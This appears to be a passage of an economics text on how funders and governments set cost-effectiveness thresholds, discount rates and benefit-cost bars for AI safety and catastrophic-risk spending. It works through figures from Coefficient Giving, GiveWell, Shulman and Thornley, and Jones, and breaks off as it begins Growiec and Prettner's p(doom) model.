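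The ratio is informative for the two ministries because taking $1 million from Uganda's health budget does more damage than taking it from Kenya's. After subtracting that damage, the Kenyan project is better. A foreign donor takes nothing from either budget, so its $1 million averts 10,000 DALYs in Uganda or 3,333 in Kenya, which makes the Ugandan project three times as good.

A low threshold should attract donors, because it means that ordinary health care in the country is short of money and a small increase in funding would do a lot of good. If the estimates are right, adding $1 million to Uganda's general health budget would avert about 8,700 DALYs, more than twice as many as the Kenyan malaria project. A donor who ranks projects by the ratio would instead treat a low threshold as a reason to give elsewhere.

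### Why AI safety projects fit national thresholds poorly

A national threshold suits an AI safety project when the country's health ministry pays for it and the country's own patients benefit. The hospital defences described earlier cost $200,000 per expected life saved. That is $10,000 per DALY averted if each life saved means 20 more healthy years, which is roughly the discounted figure for a New Zealander in their early forties. Kenya's ministry should turn them down at a threshold of $630 per DALY, because the same money would avert about 16 times as many DALYs in its clinics.

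If a foreign donor offers to pay 95 percent of the cost, the ministry's share falls to $500 per DALY and the project meets the threshold. Woods and colleagues say that only costs to the health budget count in this comparison. But the ministry should first ask whether it could spend the donor's money on something else, since the $9,500 the donor would pay per DALY would avert 15 DALYs in ordinary care.

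Research that protects everyone has no obvious national threshold. The rich-country and poor-country research teams from the first section save lives at $125,000 and $50,000 each, or $6,250 and $2,500 per DALY on the same assumption of 20 DALYs per life. If the first team works in the United States and the second in Uganda, an analyst who applies each host country's threshold will approve the first, whose cost is far below the US threshold of $50,000, and reject the second, whose cost is more than 20 times Uganda's threshold of $115. A VSL based on where the researchers work also favors the more expensive team.

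Using the threshold of the country that pays doesn't work much better. When a British science ministry funds alignment research, it gives up other research rather than NHS care, so the £13,000 that an extra QALY costs the NHS doesn't measure what the ministry gives up. A foundation gives up its next-best grant, which could be anywhere in the world.

The York economists' paper *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* has a more careful method for projects that affect several countries. It calculates the project's net value in each country with that country's own figures, then adds up the results. If a donor pays for everything, no health system gives anything up, so k drops out of the sum and only v, the value people put on their own health, remains. The values then scale with income again. If two countries have equal populations and the same cut in risk, but incomes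 of $62,500 and $1,250, then with an income elasticity of 1 the richer country accounts for 98 percent of the calculated benefit.

Thresholds also leave out much of what an AI safety project might prevent, such as stolen records or lost output. They apply only to small changes in spending. Ochalek and colleagues note that a large expense forces a health system to cut care that is more valuable, which lowers the threshold.

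## Required benefit-cost ratios and discount rates

Outside health policy, many funders use a required ratio (the lowest benefit-cost ratio they will fund) or a required rate of return (the lowest yearly return they will accept). Both are called hurdles, but a project can meet one and fail the other.

Suppose better hospital defences cost $100 million now and are expected to save 50 lives a year for ten years, in a country where the VSL is $300,000. The benefits are worth $15 million a year, or $150 million in all. A research programme also costs $100 million, produces nothing for 20 years and then yields $400 million of benefits at once. A funder that wants three dollars of benefit per dollar of cost, whenever the benefit arrives, will reject the hospital defences (a ratio of 1.5) and accept the research (a ratio of 4). A funder that wants a return of 8 percent a year will do the opposite,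 because the defences earn about 8.1 percent and the research about 7.2 percent.

### What a required ratio changes

A required benefit-cost ratio sets the cutoff for funding but doesn't change the order of projects already ranked by their benefit-cost ratios. Whether a project meets the cutoff still depends on how the analyst valued the lives.

In the two-project example, Project A saves lives for $5,000 each in a country with one hundredth of the reference country's income, and Project B saves lives for $2 million each in the reference country. If the funder requires a benefit-cost ratio of at least 3, A passes at an income elasticity of 1, where its ratio is 20, but fails at 1.5, where its ratio is 2. B has a ratio of 5 at both elasticities, so it always passes. At the higher elasticity, the funder pays for B and rejects A, even though A saves 400 times as many lives per dollar.

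A's ratio is 2,000 with a common VSL, so it stops passing when scaling by income has divided that figure down to the required ratio:

ε = ln(2,000 ÷ required ratio) ÷ ln 100

| Required ratio | A passes if the elasticity is below | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | Passes |
| 3 | 1.41 | Passes |
| 10 | 1.15 | Fails |

At elasticities between 1.30 (the break-even value) and 1.41, A ranks below B but still meets a required benefit-cost ratio of 3, so a funder with enough money would pay for both.

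The required ratio can also override a ranking by another measure. A foundation might rank projects by cost per life saved, but only after its finance office removes every project with an income-scaled ratio below 3. At an elasticity of 1.5, A would be removed before the ranking. The highest cost per life saved that the office would accept is the VSL divided by the required ratio, which is $3.3 million in the reference country and $3,300 in A's country.

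Requiring a benefit-cost ratio above 1 makes sense when money is scarce. In the earlier example of a fixed $100 million budget, each dollar could produce about $8 of benefits elsewhere, so the funder should require a ratio of about 8. A funder can find its own requirement by looking at the ratio of the last project it can afford when it funds those with the highest ratios first. This ratio falls as the budget grows and rises as better projects become available, so a requirement set years ago and never revised has lost this justification.

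Some funders also require a benefit-cost ratio above 1 to allow for optimistic estimates. This is a crude remedy because it penalises careful estimates as much as careless ones.

### How Coefficient Giving built its bar

Coefficient Giving measures the benefits of its global health and wellbeing grants relative to a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which counts as 1, according to its *Cost-Effectiveness*. That income was roughly American GDP per head when the funder adopted the method. The funder assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income (η = 1), so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100.

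In 2015, when Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell, it set its first benefit-cost threshold by requiring a grant to do more good than giving the same money to people in extreme poverty through the charity GiveDirectly. Recipients lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, while the average American had more than $34,000. After overheads of about 10 percent, the money that would double one American's income for a year would double the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients. Open Philanthropy rounded this to 100, so a grant that raised the incomes of average Americans had to raise them by at least $100 for every dollar spent.

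By 2019, GiveWell had found health programmes that it thought were 5 to 15 times as good as cash and that still needed money. Since cash counted as 100, this put the bar between 500 and 1,500, and Open Philanthropy settled on roughly 1,000. It then reviewed rough staff estimates for 33 of its own large grants, in fields such as criminal justice, immigration and scientific research. All 33 scored at least 100, but only eight reached 1,000. Open Philanthropy suspected that even these estimates were too high, because staff usually made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

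To compare health with income, the funder also needs a value for a DALY. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for a healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy valued a DALY at $50,000 until 2021 and has used $100,000 since. One of its staff says he was mistaken to think that a figure well above GDP per head must be wrong because it implied that more was at stake than the economy's total resources.

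The bar and the DALY value together determine what the funder will pay for health:

highest cost per DALY averted = value of a DALY ÷ bar

| Period | Bar | Value of a DALY | Highest cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| From 2019 | about 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 |
| From 2021 | about 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| From 2023 | about 2,100 | $100,000 | $48 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000 | $100,000 | $50 |
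| July 2026 | about 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |

The 2021 change shows why the bar alone is a poor guide to how strict a funder is. The bar's stated value stayed at 1,000, but a health grant could now cost twice as much per DALY and still meet it. After accounting for all its changes of units, Open Philanthropy estimated that the new bar was about 20 percent lower than the old one.

The latest cut came with a large increase in spending. Coefficient Giving says in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it expects much more money in future, both from its main backer, Good Ventures, and from other donors. It wants to spend some of that money early, while saving a life is still relatively cheap. It warns that the forecast depends on volatile assets and may be wrong. Late in the year the bar was still 1,000, judging by a Coefficient Giving post quoted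 in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026).

That post uses the bar to calculate how much the funder would pay for a chance of repealing the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports to American-built, American-owned and American-crewed vessels. At a bar of 1,000, the funder would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early, which implies that it values the benefits of early repeal at $170 billion. At the previous bar of 2,000, it would have paid only $850,000 for the same chance.

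Coefficient Giving uses the same DALY value in every country, so the income elasticity of the VSL doesn't affect which projects pass, but the age of the people saved does. Project A costs $250 per DALY if each life saved adds 20 healthy years, so it fails the current bar. If A mostly saved young children, whose deaths Open Philanthropy's 2021 method counted as about 51 DALYs each, it would cost $98 per DALY and just pass. The hospital defences from the first section cost $10,000 per DALY, which is 100 times too much in any country.

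### GiveWell's bar

GiveWell (2026) requires a grant to do six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is raising the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day. The benchmark is about 0.003 per dollar in GiveWell's units.

GiveWell used to describe its bar as a multiple of cash because it based the benchmark on GiveDirectly's main programme. It later concluded from new research that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, partly because of effects the benchmark doesn't include, such as benefits to the wider community. GiveWell kept the benchmark where it was and stopped tying it to the programme. A grant that only just passes is therefore about one and a half to two times as good as GiveDirectly's programme, so describing the bar as "six times cash" is now misleading.

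The bar implies a maximum price per death prevented. At six times the benchmark, a dollar must produce about 0.018 units of value. Preventing a five-year-old's death counts for 134 units, so GiveWell would pay up to about $7,400 to prevent one if the grant had no other benefits. Under the previous bar of eight times the benchmark, the limit was about $5,600. For a forty-year-old's death, the limits are about $4,800 under the current bar and $3,600 under the previous one. Project A, at $5,000 per life, would pass both bars if it saved five-year-olds, but if it saved forty-year-olds it would fail the current bar narrowly and the previous one by more.

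GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 to 6 earlier in 2026. It estimates in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that this could allow around $90 million of grants that year that it might not otherwise have made. Most of its grants are well above either bar, and the change did not affect their ranking.

### Converting one bar into another

Coefficient Giving converts a bar of 1,000 on its own scale to about 4.5 on GiveWell's. If cash counts as 100 on Coefficient Giving's scale and 1 on GiveWell's, the converted bar should be 10. The difference arises mostly because the two organisations estimate the value of the same grants differently.

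*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that in 2025 staff at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were 11 percent higher than GiveWell's on average. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more policy work and research, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022 found a gap of 27 percent. Giving both teams equal weight, Coefficient Giving now uses a conversion factor of 1.6, up from 1.18.

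It also counts health for 25 percent more than GiveWell does, relative to income, and it raised its estimate of the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health from 50 to 77 percent. The whole adjustment went from the first line to the second:

1.18 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) = 1.33

1.6 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) = 1.91

GiveWell's grants now look 44 percent better in Coefficient Giving's units than they did before, though nothing about the grants themselves has changed.

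The threefold gap matters for AI safety because grants for alignment research are more like policy work than malaria nets. Two careful teams could disagree about whether the same alignment grant clears almost any funding bar. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it didn't expect to reliably distinguish a ratio of 800 from one of 1,000 with its rough calculations.

After conversion, GiveWell's bar of 6 is about 1,330 in Coefficient Giving's units, while Coefficient Giving's own bar is 1,000. Moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest grant to GiveWell's weakest would therefore do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving gives this as its main reason for raising its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In November 2026 it promised another $3.5 billion. Reid (2026) acknowledges in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations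 for 2027–2028* that more money lowers the cost-effectiveness of the last grants, so the bars may well change again.

### Basis points per billion dollars

Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000 doesn't apply to its AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* describes a separate system for grants against global catastrophic risks, in which staff sort grants into five tiers and fund nothing below the fifth. Others have tried to set a numerical bar for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover. They usually express it as the number of basis points of risk that $1 billion must remove.

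Most of the published figures date from 2021. The last two columns of the table include only the 8 billion people now alive and assume that every existential catastrophe would kill all of them. The final column uses the OECD's income-adjusted world average VSL of $2.7 million.

| Who proposed it | Price of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost per expected life saved | Benefit-cost ratio |
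|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | 0.05 | $25,000 | 108 |
| Oliver Habryka, Long-Term Future Fund | $1 billion | 1 | $1,250 | 2,160 |
| A Rethink Priorities researcher, for urgent grants | $300 million | 3.3 | $375 | 7,200 |
| A contributor to the same discussion | $100 million | 10 | $125 | 21,600 |

The bottom bar is 200 times as demanding as the top one, largely because the four people were answering different questions. Cotra's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, which she gave in an interview, was for the last dollar Open Philanthropy would spend on such risks. She based it on research to speed up the response to new diseases, because that work could use a great deal of money, and she meant it as a cautious lower limit on cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI was more cost-effective. The others were thinking of grants that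 funders could make at the time, when there were still cheap opportunities.

Habryka called his figure a gut estimate, while the Rethink Priorities researcher worked backwards from a project that funders had recently changed their minds about. He was comfortable with $100 million per basis point, leaned towards $300 million if the grant couldn't wait, and leaned against $1 billion. A year later he thought the right price was more likely to be higher than lower.

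The $100 million figure came from assuming that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were 10 to 100 times as good as health grants that saved a life for $4,250, which gives a range of $34 million to $340 million per basis point. The figure's author said this was the wrong method because it assumes the answer. It still shows what a funder would have to believe to accept the figure.

The amount a funder can pay to remove a basis point of risk also depends on its resources. Suppose all funders together have $10 billion and the total risk is 20 percent, or 2,000 basis points. Spread evenly over all the risk, the money comes to $5 million per basis point. At $1 billion per basis point, it would run out after removing ten. The benefit of removing a basis point is far larger than either price, because the 800,000 expected lives saved are worth about $2.2 trillion at the world average VSL.

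Health spending offers another way to set a bar. Coefficient Giving will pay $100 per healthy year, or $2,000 per life if each life saved gains 20 healthy years. At that rate, reducing risk by one basis point is worth $1.6 billion, which sets a bar of about 0.6 basis points per $1 billion. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 implies a bar of 0.25 basis points per $1 billion. Cotra's lower limit is therefore less demanding than the health charities' bar if only people now alive count. Someone who accepts that limit must care about later generations or be unable to fund the health charities.

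The two research teams from the first section fall short of all these bars. Each lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of a basis point, at a cost of $10 million in the rich country and $4 million in the poor one. That is 0.01 and 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, respectively. To reach even 0.05, the rich-country team's effect would have to be five times as large and the poor-country team's twice as large. To reach Habryka's bar, the effects would have to be 100 and 40 times as large.

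### How a required return treats time

A discount rate reduces a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A benefit ten years away keeps 74 percent of its value at 3 percent a year, 51 percent at 7 percent and 32 percent at 12 percent. In general:

present value = future benefit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

If a project must have a positive net present value, the discount rate acts as a required ratio that rises with the wait. A project with a single payoff must return at least this many dollars per dollar of cost:

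| Wait for the payoff | At 3 percent | At 7 percent | At 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 10 years | 1.34 | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| 30 years | 2.43 | 7.61 | 30 |

Funders sometimes combine a high discount rate with a high required benefit-cost ratio without noticing that the two multiply. A funder that discounts at 12 percent a year and requires a ratio of 3 will reject a project whose benefits arrive in ten years unless those benefits are more than nine times the cost.

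A discount rate can change how projects rank, unlike a fixed required ratio. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million. One updates hospital software and prevents $20 million of losses two years from now. The other trains security researchers, whose work prevents $40 million of losses in 15 years.

| Discount rate | Ratio for the software | Ratio for the training | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
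| 3 percent | 1.9 | 2.6 | Training |
| 7 percent | 1.7 | 1.4 | Software |
| 12 percent | 1.6 | 0.7 | Software |

The training's benefits are twice as large but come 13 years later, so the two options are equally valuable at a discount rate of about 5.5 percent, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. At 12 percent, the training's benefits are worth less than its cost.

### The rates governments and banks use

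The United States has returned to older guidance with high discount rates. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires agencies to report the effects of regulations at both 3 and 7 percent, and the 1992 version of Circular A-94 sets 7 percent for federal investments. The version of A-4 that the Trump administration withdrew used 2 percent. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis has long asked for 7 percent, with tests at 3 and 10. In October 2024, New Zealand's Treasury replaced its default of 5 percent with 8 percent for commercial projects and 2 percent for non-commercial ones, with the 2 percent rate falling further after 30 years.

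Development banks traditionally required returns of 10 to 12 percent. World Bank guidance from 2016 suggests a discount rate of 6 percent for a typical developing country, with a higher rate where growth is faster and a lower one where it is slower. The Asian Development Bank cut its minimum return from 12 to 9 percent in 2017, with a 6 percent minimum for social projects and some others. The Inter-American Development Bank long used 12 percent.

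These differences can affect benefit-cost ratios more than the differences between projects do. A benefit 20 years away keeps 67 percent of its value at New Zealand's 2 percent rate and 26 percent at Australia's 7 percent rate. If each government published a benefit-cost ratio for the same research, with benefits 20 years away, New Zealand's would be 2.6 times Australia's. Comparing published ratios across countries requires recalculating them at one rate first.

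The higher rates mostly measure what the money could have earned elsewhere. The American 7 percent is an estimate of the average return on private investment before tax, and the banks' 10 to 12 percent was based on the assumption that capital was scarce in poor countries and therefore earned high returns. The lower rates measure how much less people value later consumption, and are estimated from either the interest on government bonds, as with the American 3 percent, or the Ramsey rule.

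### The Ramsey rule

The rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds two reasons for valuing a later dollar less:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ (delta) is impatience, the rate at which people discount later wellbeing merely because it is later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The second term uses the same η as distributional weights, so it discounts benefits to people's richer future selves and descendants much as those weights discount benefits to richer people living today. If η is 1 and people will be 2 percent richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth about 2 percent less to them then.

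The rule therefore gives higher rates to countries that are growing faster. With an impatience of 1 percent and an η of 1.5, a poor country growing at 5 percent a year gets a rate of 8.5 percent, and a rich one growing at 1.5 percent gets 3.25 percent. Poverty alone doesn't raise the rate, so a poor country that isn't growing gets 1 percent, which is lower than the rich country's rate. A bank that uses 12 percent for all its poorer borrowers can justify that by scarce capital, but not by the Ramsey rule.

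A high rate seems to count heavily against long-term safety projects in fast-growing countries. For lives, much of the effect disappears, because the VSL grows with income too. If income grows at g, the VSL grows at about ε × g, and subtracting this from the discount rate leaves:

yearly rate for lives ≈ δ + (η − ε) × g

When ε equals η, growth drops out and only impatience remains. For a benefit 20 years away, the two countries compare like this:

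| Share of value kept after 20 years | Poor country growing at 5 percent | Rich country growing at 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 20 percent | 53 percent |
| Lives, elasticity 1 | 52 percent | 71 percent |
| Lives, elasticity 1.5 | 85 percent | 82 percent |

An analyst who discounts at 8.5 percent but keeps the VSL at today's level undervalues a life saved in the poor country 20 years from now by a factor of more than 2.5 if the elasticity is 1, and more than 4 if it is 1.5. This is why the OECD tells analysts to raise the VSL with income before discounting it. If the elasticity were as high as the 2 to 3 that researchers found in Taiwan, the discount rate for lives would be negative, and later lives would count for more than present ones. An analyst who gets a negative rate should question the elasticity before acting on the result.

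The analysis above assumes that a country is spending its own money. A foreign donor is spending its own money too, so the growth of the recipients' incomes doesn't determine what it loses by waiting. If a foundation can earn 5 percent a year after inflation, $5,000 today becomes about $8,100 in ten years. If it cares equally about lives now and later, it should wait only if saving a life will then cost less than about $8,100. Coefficient Giving expects that cost to rise as more donors arrive, so it is spending sooner. It adds that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could reduce the need for aid by making poor countries much richer, which would correspond to a high growth rate (g) in the Ramsey rule.

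Governments include catastrophic risk in δ as well as impatience. HM Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 percent consists of 2 percent for growth, 0.5 percent for impatience and 1 percent for the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out a project's benefits. That last allowance reduces the value of a benefit 20 years away by about 18 percent. This is reasonable for a road or a hospital. For a project meant to make such a catastrophe less likely, the analyst should subtract the part of the allowance that represents the risk the project removes. Otherwise, the calculation will discount the project's benefits for a danger that the project reduces.

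## What one country gains from lowering its own risk

A foundation can count everyone its money protects, but a government may count only its own residents, as British guidance does. AI safety research could then look like a poor investment, because the country that pays for it lowers the risk for 8 billion people but counts only the benefit to its own residents. Whether the research still passes a cost-benefit test depends mostly on the size of the country's economy.

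### A $400 billion American programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use these estimates to put the combined risk at 17 percent or more over the century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive in that decade, so each person has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. An American's risk of dying this way within ten years is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

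Very little of the money would go to AI. The largest item is biological defence, at $176 billion, twice what the Biden administration requested over five years in its 2023 budget. A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost $122 billion. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion as a cautious estimate.

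They assume that the whole programme lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points, and count only American lives:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055 percent × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at a VSL of $7 million | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
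| Value after ten years' discounting at 7 percent | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.97 | $646 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 |

Most of these inputs are cautious. The VSL is the lowest in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which ran up to $16.5 million, and 7 percent is the higher of the two standard US discount rates. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets all the benefit at the end. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and counting only those leaves a benefit of $517 billion, still more than the cost.

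Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5. Also using the transport department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent raises it above 20.

The programme looks less worthwhile when its benefits are valued at a health-spending threshold. At $100,000 per QALY, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, the bottom of the conventional American range, the cut is worth half as much and the programme fails the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

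The weakest assumption is that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the room for a full defence and instead ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we now know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They call it a low bar, and it amounts to removing about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. With their cautious VSL and discount rate, the programme breaks even at 0.062 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of two.

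They don't estimate what the AI money would achieve by itself. With the same cautious inputs, each basis point of risk removed is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself by removing 0.15 basis points. If Ord is right about AI, that is roughly 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. The AI spending could be an excellent or a poor buy whether or not the whole programme passes a cost-benefit test, so a government can't judge it from the overall ratio of 1.6. The same is true of the pathogen network, which costs twelve times as much.

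The risk reductions from different measures also overlap. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster from which humanity never recovers, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Either safer laboratory practices that halve the first chance or a detection network that halves the second would cut the risk by half a percentage point. Once a government has done one, the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point. A country that starts paying after others have funded the best measures may therefore get less for its money than they did.

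Shulman and Thornley would include in citizens' gains what they are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to foreigners and future generations. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. People who earn a fiftieth as much would offer far less, even if they cared just as much about strangers.

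### The national test

For any project that lowers everyone's risk of death, a country can do the same calculation in one line:

national benefit-cost ratio = population × VSL × risk removed per dollar

This assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone and ignores discounting. At one basis point per $1 billion, each dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 trillion. The United States has 330 million people, whose lives are worth $3,300 trillion in total at a VSL of $10 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 330. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers the risk by ten basis points for $400 billion, or 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, which gives a ratio of 8.25. Their lower death toll, lower VSL and ten years of discounting reduce the ratio to 1.6.

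Other countries get much less from the same dollar. The table uses the average VSLs that Viscusi and Masterman calculated for each income group at an elasticity of 1:

| Country | Population | VSL | Value of removing one basis point | Ratio at one basis point per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 million | $10 million | $330 billion | 330 |
| Upper-middle-income | 100 million | $1.2 million | $12 billion | 12 |
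| Lower-middle-income | 100 million | $420,000 | $4.2 billion | 4.2 |
| Small high-income | 5 million | $6.4 million | $3.2 billion | 3.2 |
| Low-income | 100 million | $107,000 | $1.1 billion | 1.1 |

The small rich country ranks below the lower-middle-income one because the test multiplies the value of a life by the number of lives. With an elasticity of 1 and a VSL of 160 times income per person, population × VSL is 160 times national income, so removing one basis point of risk is worth 1.6 percent of a year's national income to any country.

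A project that removes one basis point per $1 billion therefore passes in any country with a national income above $62.5 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, the threshold rises to $2.5 trillion, which fewer than a dozen countries reach. At an elasticity of 1.5, a country with one hundredth of American income per person has a VSL of 16 times income per person. A basis point is then worth 0.16 percent of its national income, so the national income needed to pass is ten times as high.

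The rich-country research team from the first section removes 0.01 basis points of risk per $1 billion, and the poor-country team removes 0.025. The poor-country team ranks higher whichever country does the calculation, but the benefits exceed the costs only for some countries. An American government that counted only Americans would get benefit-cost ratios of 3.3 for the rich-country team and 8.25 for the poor-country team. The low-income country in the table would get 0.011 and 0.027, so its finance ministry could be right to refuse to fund the poor-country team even if the team worked in that country's capital city.

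### What share of income to spend

Jones asks how much of its income the United States should spend on reducing the risk from AI. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity, to limit a death risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. Once, at the end of a period of several years, there is some chance that AI kills everyone, and spending on safety during the period lowers that chance. Spending should rise until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety, a condition that Jones rearranges into:

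s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption, which for an American is $10 million ÷ $56,000, or about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk, as cautious figures:

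0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8 percent by assuming an effectiveness of 0.1, ten times the earlier value, and a risk of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the earlier value. Neither number comes from data, and one of the closing questions in the slides is what evidence exists on how well such spending works.

The condition doesn't settle the answer by itself, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. For the full model, Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove part of the risk, and that spending removes the rest at a diminishing rate:

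risk = fixed part + removable part × e^(−k × spending)

The constant k sets how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the total risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger is ten years away. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75 percent. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the total to 0.67 percent.

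Halving either the initial risk or the VSL reduces the best share to 8.3 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share is 5.9 percent. Giving future people as much weight as everyone alive today raises the best share to 29.5 percent. More effective spending can lower the share, because removing the risk costs less. If a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best share falls to 12.5 percent.

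Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk and $5 million to $15 million for the VSL. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and money did little to lower it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

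The baseline result looks wrong, however, when one compares its costs and benefits. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After discounting and allowing for the ten years that people will already have lived, Jones values a life at roughly 120 years of consumption. The lower risk is therefore worth about 0.4 years' consumption, a quarter of what it costs. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption lost to it.

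If the model included the cost of safety spending in all ten years, the first dollar spent would return about 40 cents at the baseline values, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. Many more of the 10 million runs would also end with no spending. The 1.8 percent would be a share of one year's income spread over the decade, or 0.18 percent a year.

That doesn't show that the United States should ignore AI risk, because the baseline is pessimistic about how much spending reduces it. It implies that even the first dollars remove only 0.001 to 0.002 basis points of risk per $1 billion, less than a tenth of the 0.025 that Shulman and Thornley assume. At their figure, the first dollars would return several times their cost, even counting the cost of all ten years. The two American analyses differ more than tenfold on this input, the most important one, although they appear to agree.

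### Jones's condition in a poorer country

Jones's condition contains no dollar amounts, so it is easy to apply to other countries. Only the third factor, the VSL divided by consumption, depends on income. At an elasticity of 1, the VSL falls in proportion to consumption, so the factor stays at 180 and the country should spend 1.8 percent of its income, the same share as the United States.

At an elasticity of 1.5, the share shrinks with income. If people have one hundredth of American income, their VSL is one thousandth of the American one. The factor of 180 becomes 18:

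0.01 × 1% × 18 = 0.18%

Even the first result is too generous to a poor country acting alone, because the effectiveness factor is based on percentage changes in spending, not dollars. Americans' consumption adds up to about $18.5 trillion, so 1.8 percent is $333 billion. In a country of 100 million people with one hundredth of American consumption per person, 1.8 percent is $1 billion. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that raising American spending by 1 percent, or $3.3 billion, lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. For the poor country to have the same effectiveness, an extra $10 million would have to lower the risk by just as much, so each of its dollars would have to lower the risk about 330 times as much as an American dollar.

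That is possible when the risk is local. A small country's hospitals cost less to defend than a large country's, and $10 million might protect them as well as $3.3 billion protects American ones. It isn't plausible for alignment research, where a dollar buys roughly the same reduction in risk whoever pays. In that case, the poor country should use the national test, which takes the amount of money into account. The shares of 1.8 and 0.18 percent make more sense as contributions to a joint effort that other countries also fund.

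### What a planner for all humanity would pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave countries out and imagine a planner who acts for everyone. P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. They build it from four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

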